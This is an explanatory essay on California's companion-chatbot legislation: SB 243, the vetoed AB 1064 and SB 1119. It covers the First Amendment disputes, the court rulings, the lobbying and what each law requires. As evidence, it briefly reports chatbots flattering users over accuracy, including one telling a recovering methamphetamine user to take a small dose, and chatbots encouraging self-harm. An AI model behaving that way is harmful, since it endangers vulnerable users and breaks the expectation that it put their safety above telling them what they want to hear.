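The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that three parts of SB 243 would violate the First Amendment. Courts presume that a law is unconstitutional if it is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. One sign of this is that officials have to read the message to decide whether someone has broken the law. A content-based law must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of achieving it.

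Courts apply an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, to content-neutral laws. Such a law must be narrowly tailored to a significant interest but need not be the least restrictive option. Courts are more lenient still when the state requires a business to disclose facts. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, the disclosure must be accurate, uncontroversial and reasonably related to a substantial state interest.

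The Foundation first objected to the rule against giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. It called this a blanket restriction on speech that would be subject to strict scrutiny, and doubted that addiction was serious enough to justify restricting every user, especially adults. The two halves of the rule may deserve different treatment. An inspector could detect irregular rewards from their timing, without reading what the chatbot wrote, so that half looks more like a rule about product design. But the inspector would have to read the conversation to decide whether a chatbot had encouraged someone to stay. Limiting the rule to children would have made it easier to defend, but the enacted law omits it.

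The Foundation also argued that the suicide protocol was content-based because it applied to conversations about one subject. It accepted that the state probably had a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but said operators could not tell what protocol would be legally sufficient. The bill required a protocol "including, but not limited to" a referral to a crisis service. Supporters could reply that the referral was a clear minimum. The enacted law keeps the open-ended phrase and may be more exposed to this objection than the version the Foundation criticised. The protocol originally addressed what users said about suicide, and it must now also prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content.

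The Foundation's third objection was to the warning, still in the law, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The Foundation said this assumed that every such chatbot was risky, when some might not be. If a court agreed that the warning was a disputed opinion, the lenient test for factual disclosures would not apply. The state's best reply is that the warning is modest, since it is limited to "may" and "some".

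Assembly staff thought the notice telling users they were talking to AI would probably survive a court challenge because it is factual, although a court might examine how often it had to appear. They were more worried about the annual reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California and other western states applied strict scrutiny and blocked key parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. SB 243 would similarly have made companies count conversations about suicide, though staff noted that its reports were narrower and did not concern political speech.

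Padilla told the committee he was willing to refine the reporting rule. He and other legislators with technology bills acknowledged the legal risk that day, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). Under the final law, companies count the crisis referrals they issue instead of the suicidal thoughts they detect, so the report is less about users' speech. But they must also describe their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts, and those descriptions still resemble the policy disclosures required of X Corp.

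The Foundation was not on the July or September lists of AB 1064's opponents, although that bill raised a harder constitutional question. To decide whether a chatbot could encourage disordered eating or sexual conversation, a court would have had to look at what the chatbot might write. This suggests that the court would have applied strict scrutiny, unless the state could show that it was regulating a dangerous product and not speech.

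### Is a chatbot's output speech?

A federal court in Florida had considered a version of that question two months before the committee heard AB 1064. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit, arguing that the First Amendment barred it. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its characters to the non-player characters in video games. The comparison was useful to the defence because video games are protected speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors.

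On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She also let the company rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* found this odd, given her doubt about whether the output was speech.

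Free speech advocates criticised the decision. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the civil liberties group FIRE, called the judge's analysis cursory and said that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued that she was wrong. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question in Garcia's case.

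The ruling does not bind courts in California, and it concerned a claim for damages, not the validity of a statute. But it gave the bills' supporters an argument that if a chatbot's output is not speech, AB 1064 and the part of SB 243's protocol that controls this output are easier to defend as product safety rules. Users could still argue that the state was blocking something they had a right to receive, and adults would have a stronger claim than minors. The ruling would do little to help defend SB 243's notices, warning and annual reports, because a company writes those itself and they are its own speech whatever a court decides about the chatbot.

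## Why was SB 243 signed and AB 1064 vetoed, and what came of each?

Padilla last amended SB 243 on 4 September 2025, six days before the Assembly voted on it, and the bill became law in that form. He removed the audits and the rule against unpredictable rewards, both of which the Judiciary Committee had approved in April. He also limited several duties to users known to be minors and exempted some video-game characters and voice assistants.

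### What SB 243 requires

Under the enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, an operator must:

- tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human;
- maintain a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol online;
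- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors;
- from 1 July 2027, report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year, and describe its protocols.

If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, and at least every three hours it must remind them of this and suggest a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

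These duties are weaker because they apply only when a company "knows" a user is a minor. A company that never asks for ages may owe a 13-year-old only what it owes an adult. Under the version the committee heard, every user would have received the reminders. Newsom partly closed this gap when he signed AB 1043, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that requires operating systems and app stores to pass a user's age bracket to apps. A company that receives this information will find it hard to claim it did not know a user was a minor.

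A careful company may still report higher numbers than a careless one, as under the version the committee heard. The law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods", but they no longer have to report how often they detect them.

### Supporters who changed sides

Some of SB 243's supporters withdrew their support over the September amendments. In Tech Oversight's *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025), a letter dated 7 September, advocates told Padilla that the changes would give parents "a false sense of protection" and could limit "pathways to redress". Padilla had kept the right to sue over violations, but the amended bill imposed fewer duties, which left fewer grounds for a lawsuit.

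The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew its support, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). It had warned the Judiciary Committee about unpredictable rewards in April, and Padilla had since dropped the rule against them. KFI reported that online safety advocates had withdrawn too, but did not name Common Sense Media, which had sent Torney to testify for SB 243 in April. It is unclear whether that group formally withdrew.

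The withdrawals had little visible effect on legislators. LegiScan's *CA SB243*, a bill-tracking record, shows that the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 on 10 September, with 20 members not voting. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 33 to 3 the next day. Five senators had opposed a stricter version in June.

### The final AB 1064

Bauer-Kahan also narrowed her bill in September, but she kept the prohibition at its centre. She removed the rules on face scans, social scores, emotion detection and scraped photographs, so that AB 1064 dealt only with companion chatbots. An operator could not offer one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of:

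- encouraging the child to engage in self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- having erotic or sexually explicit exchanges with the child;
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
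- putting engagement ahead of the safeguards against the other five.

The Senate passed this version 31 to 6, and the Assembly agreed to it 60 to 8, according to the Assembly's analysis of the veto. Padilla voted for it, as did Valladares, who had not voted in committee. Niello opposed it again. Three Assembly members who had voted against the bill in June (Leticia Castillo, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez) now voted for it.

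Industry groups still wanted a veto after the amendments. In a letter to Newsom on 19 September, a coalition led by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA (2025)) said the amendments "generally improve" the bill but left many of the coalition's concerns unresolved.

### Newsom's stated reasons

Newsom announced both decisions on 13 October 2025. The California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), covered SB 243 and 15 other bills. In it, Newsom said that chatbots and social media could "inspire, educate, and connect", but that technology without guardrails could endanger children. He also said California could continue to lead in AI but had to do so responsibly.

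In his veto message, which the Assembly's analysis reprints, Newsom wrote that he strongly supported Bauer-Kahan's goal and found the conduct she wanted to prevent "abhorrent". But he thought AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents needed to learn how to use AI safely and how to check its output for bias and misinformation. He cited SB 243 as the action he had already taken, and promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on it.

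Newsom could have signed both bills, though Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* described them as "dueling proposals". Signing SB 243 made his veto of AB 1064 easier to defend, because he could reject the stricter bill without leaving chatbots unregulated.

### Would AB 1064 have been a ban?

AB 1064's text did not ban companion chatbots for children outright, but it might have done so in practice, depending on what "foreseeably capable" means for a system nobody can fully predict.

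If a chatbot encourages disordered eating once in every million replies, and 20,000 children each receive 50 replies a day, a million in total, the developer should expect about one such reply a day. Each child would have just under a 2% chance of receiving one in a year. A tester who sampled 10,000 replies would have only about a 1% chance of finding one.

AB 1064 did not define "foreseeably capable." If the phrase covers anything a developer can expect its chatbot to do eventually, this chatbot fails the test, and so would probably every companion chatbot built on a current language model. A court might have read the phrase more leniently and asked whether reasonable testing would have revealed the danger. But the Legislature's findings in the bill state that safety measures become less effective in long conversations, which would have helped a plaintiff argue for the strict reading. A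 company could hardly have called a failure late in a long conversation unforeseeable after that finding.

Even on the strict reading, the ban would have been narrower than Newsom suggested, because a company could have given teenagers a version without memory or without unprompted emotional questions. But a company that removed the questions would have had to decide whether asking "How are you coping?" after a user mentioned a break-up counted as unprompted. With penalties of $25,000 per violation, some companies would probably have excluded minors to be safe. Character.AI barred them that October without any such law, although it was facing lawsuits.

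The Assembly's analysis quotes harder cases from the industry coalition. Weight-loss tips that help most users might encourage someone with an eating disorder, and the chatbot would not know about the disorder unless the user mentioned it. The coalition also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. These examples are strongest as objections to the clause on validation, which Bauer-Kahan could have deleted while keeping the rules on self-harm and sex.

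According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics said AB 1064 would have required chatbots to give factually accurate answers, leaving companies and regulators to decide what is true. That overstates the clause, which was about chatbots putting a user's wishes ahead of accuracy. A chatbot that simply got a historical fact wrong would not have been doing that.

There was good evidence for both sides on that clause. The Assembly's analysis describes an experiment in which a chatbot told a fictional taxi driver who was trying to quit methamphetamine to take a small dose to get through the week. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o four days after release because the model had become too flattering. Both cases support Bauer-Kahan's concern about chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. But the second also supports the industry's case,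 because a leading developer discovered this fault only after releasing the model.

Supporters of AB 1064 rejected the word "ban". Staff of the Assembly privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, wrote that the bill "narrowly prohibits" chatbots capable of a fixed list of the worst behaviours. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) described the bill as fundamental safety requirements for companies to meet before offering companion chatbots to minors.

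This is a good answer if companies can meet the requirements. If none can, supporters have to argue that children should go without companion chatbots until someone builds a safer one. The Legislature came close to that position in the bill's findings, where it called giving children inadequately protected chatbots "a reckless social experiment".

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought teenagers would lose something valuable. His argument is more convincing for general assistants than for companion chatbots, because a student can learn how AI works and how to spot its errors without a chatbot that remembers her secrets and asks about her feelings.

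### Did lobbying decide it?

Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies. The group sponsored the bill, so it had an obvious interest in that explanation. Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* also reported that the veto followed weeks of lobbying, but gave no figure for the spending.

Newsom's reasoning resembles that of the industry coalition, which had argued that AB 1064 "effectively BANS" anyone under 18 from general-purpose AI and would put California students at a disadvantage. The lobbyists may have persuaded him, or he may have noticed the same problem in the drafting himself. The coalition also warned that the bill would harm California companies and threaten innovation, but Newsom did not mention this in his veto message, so any claim that he acted to protect the industry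 is an inference.

Axios reported that it was unclear what changes would satisfy Newsom, whose office did not respond to its questions. Supporters of the bill said they were open to discussing a new one with his administration.

### From the veto to Adam's Law

The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. AB 1064 had passed both houses with more votes than that, but legislators let the veto stand. CalMatters records that they struck the veto from the agenda on 22 January 2026.

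The California Senate Judiciary Committee had already heard Padilla's SB 300 on 13 January. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), describes it as a bill that "bolsters" the law on companion chatbots. Padilla's larger bill, SB 1119, followed in February. Wicks introduced a similar bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly, with Bauer-Kahan as co-author.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI had also put forward ballot proposals. The California Chamber of Commerce preferred to keep the matter in the Legislature. In a letter about AB 2023 on 8 June, CalChamber (2026) and its allies warned that ballot initiatives could limit input from legislators and interested groups. They called the bill an important step in the right direction, but opposed it unless Wicks amended it.

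The Judiciary Committee passed SB 1119 on 21 April (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*) and AB 2023 on 23 June (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*), each by 13 to 0. On 30 August Senator Steve Padilla had AB 2023 moved to the Senate's inactive file. SB 1119 went forward alone, with Bauer-Kahan and Wicks as joint authors, and the Assembly passed it the next day. *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, gives the floor votes as 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

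SB 1119 is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. It combines parts of both 2025 bills:

| | SB 243, signed 2025 | AB 1064, vetoed 2025 | SB 1119, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on harmful replies | Protocol on suicide and self-harm, measures against sexual content for known minors | Chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of six kinds of behaviour | Reasonable measures to prevent a longer list |
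| Which users count as children | Those the operator knows are minors | Those the operator knows are minors, then from 2027 anyone not reasonably found to be an adult | Operator must determine age or protect everyone as a child |
| Time limits for children | None, but a reminder every three hours | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Independent audits | None | None | First by 2029, then every two years |

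SB 1119's most important change from AB 1064 is the phrase "reasonable measures". Under SB 1119, the developer in the earlier example, whose chatbot fails once in a million replies, could offer it to children after taking reasonable measures to prevent those failures. But SB 1119 covers a longer list of chatbot behaviors than AB 1064. The text, reproduced by CalMatters, also includes simulated romantic interest in a child, claims to be conscious, excessive flattery, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

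Chatbots' memory of past conversations must also be off by default for children, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. The bill's co-authors include Senator Wahab, who had wanted a stricter SB 243, and Kate Sanchez, a Republican who voted against AB 1064 in June 2025 but later supported its final version.

The Legislature weakened SB 1119 in some respects before passing it. *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, an April document by the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, described annual audits, but the final law requires them every two years. Legislators also dropped a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. A child who suffers actual harm can still sue, and Padilla's office said this right covers violations of the rules on crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful replies. Public prosecutors can also enforce the law.

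OpenAI supported the bill, saying the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Newsom's signature fits his stated reason for the 2025 veto, because he accepted strict rules once they no longer threatened to exclude minors. It also fits the lobbying explanation, because a leading AI company supported the bill this time.

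If a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text requires the operator either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to connect the child directly to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. These requirements are less strict than Lecher's report, which says that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

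SB 1119 also replaces SB 243's three duties towards known minors with its own. The new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the bill sets no later date for deleting the old ones, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, when most new California laws do. For the six months in between, state law would apparently require neither the three-hour reminders nor the measures against sexual content for minors. SB 243's suicide protocol and general notice remain in force throughout.

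SB 243 has had little time to show results because it took effect in January 2026. It has no public penalty, so enforcement depends mainly on lawsuits by injured users. The Raine family's case cannot test the law because Adam died before it was enacted. Operators do not have to send the state their first figures on crisis referrals until after July 2027.
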